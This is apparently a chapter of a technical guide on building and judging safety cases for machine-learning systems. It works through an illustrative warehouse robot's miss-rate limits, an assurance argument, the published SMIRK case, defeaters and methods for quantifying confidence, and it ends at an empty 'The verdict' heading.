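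| Speed, load, lens or camera position | Any change | Recalculate the stopping distance and repeat the affected tests |

The limits for back-up stops come from the target miss rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters. At that rate, the fleet can expect about 10 network misses in 100,000 encounters a year, or 0.8 a month, and the back-up would catch nearly all of them. Four or more in a month would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. If the miss rate rose tenfold, the monthly limit would have a 97% chance of detecting the rise within a month.

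A doubling of the back-up stop rate is harder to detect. The monthly limit has only a 9% chance of revealing it in any given month, so the team also needs the yearly count. The probability of seventeen or more back-up stops in a year is about 3% at the permitted rate and 78% at twice that rate. Slow drift could therefore continue for a year or more before the count revealed it, which is a good reason to watch the inputs and markers as well.

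Every action in the table reduces the risk without retraining the network, which would require a new final test.

The count of back-up stops also misses failures that both devices share. In an aisle too dark for either device to detect people, the back-up never triggers, so the count stays at zero while people are in danger. The team needs a record that does not depend on either device, such as near-miss reports from workers or data from the radio tags it used to check the test labels.

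## Assembling the overall acceptance argument

The robot's team now has dozens of criteria, covering labels, miss rates, back-ups and drift. The robot could meet all of them and still be too dangerous if nobody has checked that the limits together keep the risk tolerable. Clause 7.3 of TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards text) makes this check part of the overall acceptance argument, which has to show that the chosen criteria "harmonize" with a risk rule such as ALARP or MEM.

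ISO/IEC suggest an assurance case as one form for the argument, but they don't define "harmonize" or describe the steps. The term is more useful if read strictly, to mean that an engineer should be able to calculate the system's risk from the limits in the criteria, and that the result should satisfy the rule. On a looser reading, the criteria only have to be compatible with the rule, and almost anything would pass. For example, a limit of 98% accuracy per image doesn't contradict ALARP.

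### The robot's argument

The argument below follows the stricter reading. Each claim rests on the claims indented beneath it. (All figures for the robot are illustrative.)

- The risk of the robots striking people in this warehouse is tolerable.
  - No worker's risk of death from the robots exceeds 1 in 100,000 a year.
    - The robots strike people at most 1.2 times per million operating hours.
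      - People enter a robot's path at most once per operating hour.
      - The network misses at most 1 in 10,000 of these people.
        - The test encounters have the same mix of people and situations as the warehouse.
        - In 30,000 test encounters, correctly labelled and counted, the network missed nobody.
        - The robots run exactly the network that the team tested.
        - If the warehouse drifts outside the tested conditions, the robots slow down or stop.
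      - The back-up catches at least 99 of every 100 people the network misses.
      - Faults in the cameras, stop check, motor and brakes add at most 0.2 collisions per million hours.
      - Where racks hide people, the robots drive slowly enough to stop for anyone who steps out.
    - With padded bumpers, at most 1 in 1,000 collisions is fatal.
    - No worker accounts for more than 8% of encounters.
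  - The robots cause fewer deaths than the older robots they replace.
  - No further safety measure is reasonably practicable.

The three claims directly under the top one apply MEM, GAMAB and ALARP. They are sufficient only because the company has decided that "tolerable" means meeting all three rules. No test can confirm that decision, so the safety case should record who made it and whether the workers agreed. The first two claims cover only deaths, so if the robots often bruise ankles, the argument needs another branch for injuries.

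Each worker's risk can be calculated from the collision rate. At 1.2 collisions per million hours, the fleet's 100,000 hours a year lead to an expected 0.12 collisions and 0.00012 deaths. A worker who accounts for 8% of encounters then has a yearly risk of 9.6 × 10⁻⁶, just under the limit. The packer who accounted for half of all encounters would have a risk of 6 × 10⁻⁵, so the company has to move her packing station before it can claim that every worker's risk is within the limit. The expected 0.00012 deaths also support the comparison with the older robots, which caused 0.0004.

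The collision rate combines several claims. People whom both the network and the back-up miss account for one collision per million hours, which was the whole allowance in the earlier calculation. The full argument also needs an allowance for the rest of the equipment, and the team can add 0.2 collisions per million hours for this because the total still satisfies MEM.

The claim about racks covers collisions that happen even when everything works. Suppose a worker steps out 0.8 metres ahead of a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second. Both devices detect her immediately, but the robot needs 1.35 metres to stop, whereas at 1 metre per second it would need 0.76 metres. Without a speed limit near the racks, the collision rate could be far too high even if all the detection claims were true.

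The test supports a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 for the network at 95% confidence. The rate in service could still be higher if the test encounters were unrepresentative, wrong labels hid misses, the robots ran a different version, or the warehouse changed. The four claims under the miss rate rule out these possibilities, and most of the criteria for data, verification and monitoring belong under those claims.

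Some criteria have no obvious place in this branch. Once the network has passed the encounter test, the share of correct pixels adds little evidence about whether it misses 1 person in 10,000. Pixel limits and cross-validation fit better under the ALARP claim, as evidence that the team did what it reasonably could to reduce misses. Robustness proofs can help show that small differences between the test images and the warehouse do not matter. If a criterion supports no claim, either the team does not need it or the argument has a gap.

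The ALARP claim needs its own calculation. The remaining risk over ten years is 0.0012 expected deaths, worth about £1,600 at HSE's 2003 value for preventing a death. Counting deaths alone and using a disproportion factor of three, the company could reject a measure that costs more than about £4,800 for the whole fleet. HSE's good-practice rule also requires the claim to include a comparison with laser scanners.

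### What process evidence adds to a failure rate

Most of this argument concerns the robot itself. Safety engineers call this a product argument, as opposed to a process argument, which concerns how people developed and assessed the product.

Process evidence matters most where it shows whether to believe a measurement. A perfect score in the final test means much less if the team tried 20 versions and reported the one that passed, and reviewers can find that out only from the test log.

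Reviewers can also use process evidence to identify what a test may have left out. For example, a reviewer who reads the minutes of the hazard workshop might notice that nobody who works in the warehouse attended.

However, good process cannot make up for a bad result. If the network misses 9 people in 30,000 encounters, its measured miss rate is 3 in 10,000, even if the labelling policy is excellent. The team also cannot convert good practice into a failure rate. Even in conservative Bayesian inference, the experts have to supply the probability themselves.

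Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, would give process more weight. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that tests such as bird strikes on propellers are only one part of the case. In their view, a developer who only tests a finished AI system and finds no problem has skipped most of the work. This is a good objection to relying on a final test alone. But an aircraft engineer can often calculate how much stronger a thicker part will be, while the robot's team cannot calculate how many misses another 500 images of kneeling people will prevent. Process evidence is therefore a weaker substitute for measurement in a trained network than in an aircraft.

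Following a standard is also process evidence, and the choice of standard needs a reason. Loba and colleagues note that there is no agreed state of the art for deciding which documents apply to automated vehicles, and that new documents appear frequently, some of them competing. They distinguish conformance with voluntary standards from compliance with the law, and place both under the process argument.

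### Recording assumptions and scope

Some claims depend on people outside the team. Adler and Klaes propose dividing the safety case into modules, one for each component. Each module gives a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions, and the manufacturer checks that another module guarantees each assumption. For example, the depth network's module might assume ten sharp images a second, which the camera supplier's module would have to guarantee.

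Other assumptions are not guaranteed by any component. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their temperature, which fails if their clothing hides the heat. The manufacturer then has to restrict what workers wear, so the assumption becomes a condition of use.

For the robot, the record might include these entries:

| Assumption | Who supports it | How to check it in service | Effect if it is wrong |
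|---|---|---|---|
| At most one encounter per robot per hour | Warehouse operator | Robot logs | Two per hour raise collisions to 2.2 per million hours |
| Floors are dry | Warehouse operator | Floor inspections | With half the grip, the robot needs 1.9 metres to stop |
| Low light in at most 5.3% of encounters | Warehouse operator | Light sensors | The network exceeds its miss limit |
| At most 1 in 1,000 collisions is fatal | Bumper manufacturer | No practical check | Every estimate of deaths rises in proportion |

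The fleet is expected to have about one collision every eight years, so nobody will learn from experience what share of collisions are fatal. That figure has to come from impact tests and injury research, and the safety case should state this.

Adler and Klaes recommend safety performance indicators for assumptions that can be measured, an approach they take from UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. Each indicator attaches a measurement to a particular claim or assumption, so when the measurement crosses its limit, the team knows which part of the argument no longer holds. For instance, if encounters rise to two per hour, the team needs to recalculate the collision rate, but the network's test result is still valid.

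Scope needs the same care. Loba and colleagues propose a separate contextualisation argument that explains the system, its operating conditions and the developer's terminology to outside reviewers. They compare it to onboarding a new employee. For the robot, it would state, among other things, that "encounters" are counted by person, not by image, since a reviewer who confused the two would misread every rate in the case.

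### Where the templates put the thresholds

A team need not invent the structure of its argument. The published templates differ mainly in how much of it they cover:

| Template | Top claim | Where thresholds enter |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | The component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it, in the defined environment | Before the argument starts, with the system's safety requirements |
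| Adler and Klaes | The learned model is sufficiently safe | Directly under the top claim, as target failure probabilities |
| Loba and colleagues | The vehicle poses no unreasonable risk | In the product argument, as global and scenario-based risk criteria |

The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. At each stage the engineer fills in a ready-made argument pattern. AMLAS takes acceptable risk targets as an input and explicitly assumes that the requirements allocated to the component are correct. The safety case for the whole system has to support that assumption.

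For the robot, an AMLAS argument would therefore start at the network's limit of 1 miss in 10,000. The argument could be flawless even if a weak back-up made the robots too dangerous. AMLAS is strong on showing that the network meets its limit, but a team that uses it has to argue separately that the limit and the back-up together make the robots safe enough.

Adler and Klaes cover more of the connection because they pair the target with an ALARP claim. In their structure, the specification and operation phases support both, construction and analysis support only the ALARP claim, and testing supports only the target. The structure does not calculate the target, though. In 2022 they reported that a research project was examining whether the structure could count as an instance of AMLAS.

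Loba and colleagues derive their argument structure from ten requirements, some from the literature and some from their experience of creating and assessing such arguments. They chose "absence of unreasonable risk" as the top claim because people understand "safe" differently, and some take it to mean no risk at all. The developer has to define both global and scenario-based criteria, show that the vehicle meets them, and keep checking that it does in service. A separate soundness argument covers the remaining uncertainty in the case.

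For miss rates, the weighted sum over situations partly answers the open question of how the two kinds of criteria connect. If 1% of encounters involve kneeling people, the robot's global limit is satisfied by limits of 1 in 200 for them and 1 in 20,000 for everyone else, or by limits of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 11,000. Scenario limits can thus establish the global limit, provided the shares are right and the list of scenarios is complete. The global limit does not determine the scenario limits, so somebody has to decide how much extra risk a kneeling packer may bear.

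Under the road-vehicle standards, developers derive thresholds for the AI component using ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as a camera's inability to see in glare. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers start from a global criterion based on a rule such as GAMAB and break it down into measurable targets for classes of scenario. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for the AI component. Loba and colleagues cite it to support their claims that the argument has to do more than collect documents from the development process and that it should distinguish product evidence from process evidence.

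*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists parts that a team can combine. There are three types of claim (about assertions, constraints and capabilities), five types of argument (demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based and normative) and seven families of evidence, including expert judgement, formal methods and field data. The types are meant to overlap. For the robot, the comparison with older robots would presumably be a comparative argument and the calculation of deaths a risk-based one.

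A catalogue like this can show when an argument relies heavily on one kind of evidence. For instance, the claim about the network's miss rate relies almost entirely on tests. The catalogue also includes a pattern for accepting risk against a threshold, but each project has to justify the threshold.

### SMIRK: a complete published case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes how a team carried out the full AMLAS process for SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake whose data specification served as an example earlier. SMIRK assists a human driver on country roads at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. Even for these ideal conditions, the safety case consists of 34 items.

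SMIRK's radar first looks for an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks whether the image resembles the training data. The cage uses a second network to compress and reconstruct the image, and rejects the image if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. The car brakes only if the cage accepts the image.

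The top safety requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers split it into two requirements, to identify pedestrians and to reject input unlike the training data. They considered missing a pedestrian a more severe hazard than braking for no reason, but noted that the driver can still brake if the system misses someone. The driver can do almost nothing about unnecessary braking.

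They then set measurable limits. The results below come from the independent verification data:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

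The network alone produces too many false detections, so SMIRK needs the cage. Within 80 metres, the cage removes 307 false detections but adds 2,762 misses, or nine misses for each false detection removed.

The paper concludes that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row contradicts this. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while the results table uses a limit of 3%. With the cage, SMIRK meets only the 3% limit.

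The additional misses are also uneven, with male pedestrians in 2,546 of the 2,762 (92%). The only adult man in the verification data is a construction worker, and the training data contain no one in work clothes, so the cage presumably treats him as unfamiliar. The three pedestrians in the verification data appear in the same scenarios, so each should account for about a third of the images within 50 metres. On that basis, SMIRK misses the construction worker in about 8% of his images, above the 7% limit, although another requirement is that appearance must not matter. The paper instead looks more closely at children, whom it calls the most troublesome group.

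Once SMIRK's cage rejects an object, that object stays rejected. For the warehouse robot, the safe response to an unfamiliar image is to slow down or stop, but SMIRK responds to one by not braking.

The complete system did better than these single-image results. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, four of which included the construction worker. The images that the cage rejects may therefore come too late in an approach to matter, but a safety case should demonstrate this because the image results suggest otherwise.

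SMIRK still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left about one second before impact. These runs count as passes because the criterion required SMIRK to brake, not to avoid a collision. Likewise, when the worker steps out from behind a rack, the component can meet its requirement while the system fails to prevent the collision.

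Another 25 runs, with small random changes to the scenarios, also passed. The 50 runs are not a random sample of real driving, and even if they were, 50 successes would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6%, at 95% confidence.

The larger gap is that SMIRK's documents don't link these results to a risk rule. Under TR 5469, making that link is the purpose of the overall argument. The documents trace requirements carefully down to data and tests, but the system safety requirement includes no tolerable accident rate, which under AMLAS should come from the system's safety process. Without that rate, no calculation connects a 7% miss rate per image to a number of collisions or deaths. The developers instead took the 93% limit from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that it worked for SMIRK.

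The developers also warn that using simulated data is a particular weakness for the examples without pedestrians. Those examples use simple shapes, so they give little evidence about how SMIRK would react to a deer. The cage is so unreliable within 10 metres that the developers switch it off there. They also found the usual scores hard to interpret, because a badly drawn box around a real child counts as a false detection even though braking would be right.

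### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model can receive almost any text or image, so nobody can list its possible inputs or sample them in realistic proportions, and a limit such as 1 in 10,000 has no definite meaning. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three alternative arguments: the system is unable to cause the harm, other measures control it, or people can trust it not to cause harm although it could. Lee and colleagues note that developers discover such a model's capabilities only after training, often lack a stable correct answer to score it against, and may depend on a supplier who updates it without notice. An argument from inability can therefore fail after an update, or when somebody finds a better prompt. Feakins and colleagues object that many of these safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment, and call for evidence from development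 through to decommissioning. A company that needs such a model only for a narrow task, such as sorting maintenance reports by urgency, can reuse much of the robot's argument if it blocks every other use, because it can then sample real reports and count the urgent ones that the model misses.

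## Judging whether the argument is good enough

The people who wrote the robot's safety case want to deploy it, so someone else has to judge their argument. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that assessors review the developer's case rather than rebuild it. The assessors may commission their own analyses and set out their conclusions in a "sentencing statement".

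An assessor has four things to check. Each claim has to follow from the claims beneath it. The evidence has to be valid for the claim it supports. Somebody must have looked for reasons to doubt the case and answered them. Whatever doubt remains has to be small enough to accept. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing safety cases, has rules for all four. (All figures for the robot are illustrative.)

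### Checking the steps

In Assurance 2.0, the subclaims that support a claim must together guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the claim, either the reasoning step is a fallacy or a subclaim is missing. A step can have a side-claim, which gives the conditions under which the subclaims are enough. For example, when a step divides a risk by its causes, the side-claim is that the list of causes is complete.

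The safety argument for the robot derives the limit of 1.2 collisions per million operating hours from five claims, about the encounter rate, the network, the back-up, other faults and the speed near racks. The side-claim is that nothing else leads to a collision. An assessor who checks the robot's list of safety functions will find muting, which temporarily suspends a protective function, perhaps while the robot docks at a conveyor. If somebody steps in front of the robot while the protective stop is muted, the robot can hit them even though both devices detect them. None of the five claims covers this, so the step fails until the team adds one that does, for instance that the robot never moves faster than 0.1 metres per second while the stop is muted.

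Software can check that the argument has a single top claim and that every branch ends in evidence or a stated assumption, but it takes a person to notice the muting.

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls, and they expect near-complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody understands the depth network that well, but the robot's argument can still come close to their standard if its claims state the uncertainty explicitly. For example, a test can support a claim that gives a miss rate, a confidence level and the conditions under which both hold, though it cannot guarantee that the network never misses anyone.

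### Checking the evidence

Assurance 2.0 separates the claim about what was measured from the useful claim that the measurement is meant to support. For the robot, the measured claim is that a scoring script counted no misses in 30,000 recorded encounters. The useful claim is that the network misses at most 1 person in 10,000 in this warehouse. An assessor has to ask how the measured claim could be true and the useful claim false.

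Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the gap with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes on returning aircraft and found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage but only 1.11 on the engines. Using this count to justify armouring the fuselage would have been a mistake, because aircraft with many holes in the engines had not come back to be counted. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised armouring the engines. The robot's team could make the same mistake with a video archive that saves a clip whenever the robot brakes, because it would contain hardly any of the people the robot failed to notice.

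Evidence also has to distinguish a good network from a bad one. One measure of this is the ratio

P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

A network that misses 1 person in 100,000 has a 74% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss, while one that misses 11 in 100,000 has about a 3.7% chance. The better network is therefore about 20 times as likely to pass this test. Suppose the better network also has a 95% chance of meeting the limit for correct pixels, and the worse one has a 90% chance. The better network is then only 1.06 times as likely to meet that limit, so the pixel results are almost no evidence about dangerous misses, even if they take up 50 pages of the safety case.

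Bloomfield and Rushby recommend diverse evidence. A network that has passed one test is likely to pass another of the same kind, so the second pass adds little evidence.

### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a log showing that the back-up stopped the fleet 40 times in a year when the claimed miss rate implies about 10 stops. An undercutting defeater only removes the grounds for believing the claim.

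Eliminative argumentation, a method developed by John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, builds confidence by listing such doubts and eliminating them one at a time. Here is how it might work for the claim that the test encounters have the same mix of people and situations as the warehouse.

The assessor notes that the volunteers in the test recordings walked upright and faced the robot, whereas warehouse staff often back out of an aisle pulling a trolley that hides their legs. This doubt is undercutting because it questions whether the test represents the warehouse, but doesn't show that the network misses such people. To answer it, the team reviews a month of site video and finds a pulled trolley in 3% of encounters, compared with only 12 of the 30,000 encounters in the test.

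With no misses in twelve encounters, the miss rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Trolleys alone could then cause 66 misses in every 10,000 encounters, while the limit for all causes combined is 1. The defeater has therefore not been rebutted, and the claims that depend on the test mix, from the network's miss rate up to the risk for each worker, are no longer supported.

The team could stage 3,000 trolley encounters. If the network missed nobody, the result would support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for trolleys, which would use up 30% of the overall allowance. All other encounters would then have to meet a limit of about 1 in 13,900, and supporting that would take 41,500 encounters without a miss. Alternatively, the warehouse could ban trolleys from the robots' aisles. That would be much cheaper, but it adds a new claim, that people obey the ban, and somebody should look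 for defeaters of that claim too.

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases, 12 of whom had used defeaters. One said their organisation had produced a safety case for each release of a product before it tried defeaters, which then exposed about 25 problems nobody had seen, about 12 of them hard to fix.

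The practitioners disagreed about whether to keep a defeater in the case after resolving it. Some would keep it as a record, while others feared that it would invite undue criticism from readers who don't know the method. The defeater should stay in the robot's case, since a future warehouse manager who cannot see the reason for the trolley ban will probably lift it.

Researchers also disagree about whether resolving a defeater should add confidence or only restore the confidence that was there before. Goodenough and colleagues count each resolved defeater in favour of the case. They write 7|9 when a team has resolved seven of nine, and call this a Baconian probability. This count gives a defeater about a misprint the same weight as the one about the trolleys, and a team can improve its score by rewording ordinary claims as defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) ties confidence to the severity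 of the defeaters as well as their number, which seems more sensible.

It is also unclear when to stop looking for doubts, as several of the practitioners complained. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the case must be indefeasible, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. This defines the goal, but the assessor still has to judge when the team has reached it. A workable rule would be to stop when two new reviewers in a row have found nothing that changes the decision.

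### Doubt that remains

Some doubts survive because removing them would cost too much or take too long. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* takes three categories of such doubt from Bloomfield and Rushby and adds a fourth, contextual doubt:

| Kind of doubt | What it concerns | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | Whether the reasoning hangs together | The list of causes of collisions may be incomplete |
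| Evidential | Whether the evidence is good enough | The share of collisions that kill rests on a few impact tests |
| Interior | Whether valid reasoning is sound in this context | The stopping distance is right for dry floors, but rain blows in at the loading doors |
| Contextual | Conditions outside the developer's control | The warehouse may hire staff who have never worked near robots |

For each doubt, the assessor considers how likely it is to matter and how bad the result would be. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider how many doubts there are, because hundreds of minor ones may add up to a serious one.

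Even a doubt that sounds small can dominate the risk. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the network misses at most 1 person in 10,000, but has no idea what the rate is if that claim is false. In the worst case, the network then misses everyone. The probability that it misses the next person is therefore at most

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05

This bound is about 1 in 20, or 500 times the limit. Almost all of it comes from the 5% doubt about the claim. Raising confidence in the claim to 99% would only reduce the bound to about 1 in 100.

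It helps much more to show how bad the network could be if the claim is false. If the team can show that the network finds at least 99 of 100 people even then, the bound falls to 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006, or six times the limit. But the assessor must be almost certain of this second claim, because any doubt about it means the network might again miss everyone.

Further encounters without a miss also shrink the bound, provided that they are not part of the reason for being 95% sure. Let q be the miss rate if the claim is false. After n further encounters without a miss, the probability of missing the next person is at most the largest value, over all possible q, of

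(0.95 × 0.0001 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.05 × q × (1 − q)ⁿ) / (0.95 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.05 × (1 − q)ⁿ)

| Further encounters without a miss | Highest probability of missing the next person |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 20 |
| 10 | 1 in 520 |
| 100 | 1 in 3,500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8,400 |

The bound falls quickly because a network bad enough to dominate the risk would soon miss someone. Bloomfield and Rushby use a similar argument for aircraft. Without any other information, n hours without a failure give only about a 50% chance of another n hours without one. If engineers were already 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, they can expect another 10n failure-free hours. A learned network certainly has faults, so the argument for the robot has to start from a miss rate instead.

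The new encounters must also be able to reveal the problem that worries the assessor. If the 5% doubt is about trolleys, 1,000 encounters can reduce it only if some involve trolleys and someone records the misses.

### A number for the whole argument

Several methods extend this kind of calculation from a single claim to a complete argument. Many recent ones use subjective logic. Besides belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, an opinion includes a base rate a, which is the probability somebody would assign to the claim without any evidence, often 0.5. The expected probability is b + a × u. With a base rate of 0.5, the opinions (b, d, u) = (0, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) both give 0.5, but the first means there is no evidence and the second means there is plenty, evenly divided for and against the claim.

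Suppose an auditor checks 98 labels from the robot's test set and finds 97 right and 1 wrong. Using the conversion from counts described earlier, the opinion is (0.97, 0.01, 0.02). A second auditor checks 98 other labels and finds them all right, which gives (0.98, 0, 0.02). An operation called cumulative fusion combines the two:

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂) = 0.039 / 0.0396 ≈ 0.985

u = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂) = 0.0004 / 0.0396 ≈ 0.010

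Disbelief is the remaining 0.005. A single audit of all 196 labels would give the same result. But if both auditors had checked the same 98 labels, fusion would still halve the uncertainty, even though the second audit would have added almost no new evidence.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies subjective logic to whole arguments in Goal Structuring Notation. Each goal, assumption and piece of evidence gets an opinion. One operation combines subclaims that must all be true, another combines alternatives when any one is enough, and fusion combines several sources of support for the same claim. Each link also needs two opinions, one on whether the conclusion holds if the premise is true and one on whether it holds if the premise is false.

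Their example has seven goals and three pieces of evidence, to which they assign these opinions:

| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sn1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sn2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sn3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Result for the top goal | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top goal reaches only 0.86, because the longest chain has three links that each pass on 95% of the belief (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). A team that added more intermediate claims to make its argument easier to check would get a lower score. One goal in the example has no evidence. It hardly affects the result, because fusing an opinion with complete uncertainty leaves the opinion unchanged, but a reviewer would see the gap at once in the drawing.

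Herd and colleagues also vary their opinion of an assumption. The case they label "full uncertainty" has a disbelief of 1 and an uncertainty of 0, so it represents certainty that the assumption is false. They acknowledge that the method often relies on independence that does not exist, for instance when several metrics use the same data set, and that people need better ways to choose the many input opinions. The example shows how to do the calculation, but not that 0.74 is the right amount of confidence.

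### Updating the number in service

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes how to update such opinions while the system runs. The method attaches a safety performance indicator to a claim and treats each violation of the indicator's limit as evidence against the claim.

One test of this approach used a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks in a driving simulator. The network had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in earlier tests, which gives a belief of 0.956. Some uncertainty was added to allow for doubts about the data. During a simulated drive, a monitor checks ten frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Frames without a violation slowly raise belief in the claim. A violation immediately turns some of the belief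 into disbelief, which is a harsher penalty than an ordinary Bayesian update.

Belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly in a drive with violations, while in a drive without them belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short night drive produced too little evidence to remove the uncertainty.

The published rule can raise confidence when it should not. It counts a frame with no cones as a success, so a long drive on an empty road would increase confidence in the network. So would a drive in which the network missed four cones out of ten, because the rule also counts a frame with that many misses as a success. For the robot, the team should count only encounters and choose a limit close to the claimed miss rate. The team also needs a separate record of misses, such as the one from the radio tags.

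Herd, Heinemann and colleagues assume that successive groups of frames are independent, but plan to relax this assumption. For a robot that records ten frames a second, two successive groups would usually show the same worker.

### The case against the numbers

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in an argument. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, five used Bayesian networks, five used theories of evidence such as the one behind subjective logic, and two used other approaches. Graydon and Holloway changed the examples that the methods' inventors had published and found that every method could produce implausible results. They concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

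Bloomfield and Rushby have since given up two of their earlier methods for general use. One multiplied together the confidence in each subclaim. The robot's argument has 12 bottom-level claims, so if the assessor is 95% confident in each, this method gives 0.95¹², or 54%. The other added up the doubts, which gives 12 × 5% = 60% doubt and 40% confidence. Both results depend mostly on the size of the argument.

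In reply to Graydon and Holloway, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the methods fail because they use one number to judge both the logic and the strength of an argument. Bloomfield and Rushby would check the logic first and calculate confidence only for arguments that pass. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a new method in which the calculation depends on why a claim has several subclaims. For example, if two independent kinds of evidence support the same claim, the method multiplies the doubts.

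In their worked example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. The combined doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this by their 90% confidence that the two kinds of evidence are diverse and independent enough, to get 89.5%.

This result is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so adding the static analysis appears to have made the claim less credible. Yet Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for overlapping evidence never gives less confidence than the stronger piece of evidence does alone, which here is 95%. If confidence is 99.5% when the evidence is independent and 95% when it is not, the weighted average is about 99%. Bloomfield and Rushby state that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect the new method, but their own example looks like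 the same kind of problem.

When the subclaims cover separate hazards, the method takes a weighted average of the assessor's confidence in each. If a hazard with 10% of the weight had no support and the assessor were 99% confident about the rest, the average would still be 89%. The logical check is supposed to reject such an argument before anyone calculates the average.

Avoiding numbers has risks, as does relying on them. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite their engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather.

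For the robot, these methods are most defensible for comparing parts of one argument, for example to see whether better labels or a better test of the back-up would reduce doubt more. A rule such as "accept at 90%" would be hard to justify, because no one has shown that arguments that score 90% are right nine times out of ten. The network's miss rate differs from such a score because it is part of a claim about the robot, which further encounters can prove wrong.

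### How people review safety cases

Practitioners rarely use the numerical methods. All 19 people Diemert and colleagues interviewed relied on review by peers or independent reviewers, and nine used checklists. Only two had calculated confidence for a real system, and 13 viewed doing so negatively. They doubted that the results were trustworthy and found them hard to interpret. One method needs three or four numbers for each element, so a real argument with about 500 elements would need well over 1,500.

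Review is popular, but only five of the 19 participants described checking each reasoning step, and one thought the industry relied on peer review too much. Only six had used confidence assessment results to help decide whether to deploy a system. Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional contacts. The interviews recorded opinions and experiences, so they describe what reviewers do but don't measure how many faults reviewers miss.

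Engineers completed a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft in 2005. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this and missed serious design flaws. The independent adviser failed to check the work properly.

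Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People can make this mistake by treating a robot's year without a collision as evidence that it is safe, when only about one collision is expected across the fleet every eight years. Haddon-Cave recommended the name "risk case" to direct attention to danger. Feakins and colleagues report that authorities including the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

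A company can test its reviewers by planting ten known flaws in a copy of the safety case. If the reviewers find only six, they have probably overlooked many of the real flaws too. The planted flaws should include missing claims, like the one about muting, because these are harder to notice than wrong numbers.

Language models could take the same test before anyone uses them as reviewers. So far, Bloomfield and Rushby have taken part in experiments that give the models a narrower task, translating each claim into a fixed form that names an object, a property and an environment. Logic software then analyses the result. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) applies such software to Assurance 2.0 cases. People still have to judge whether the reasoning and evidence are convincing.

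### The verdict

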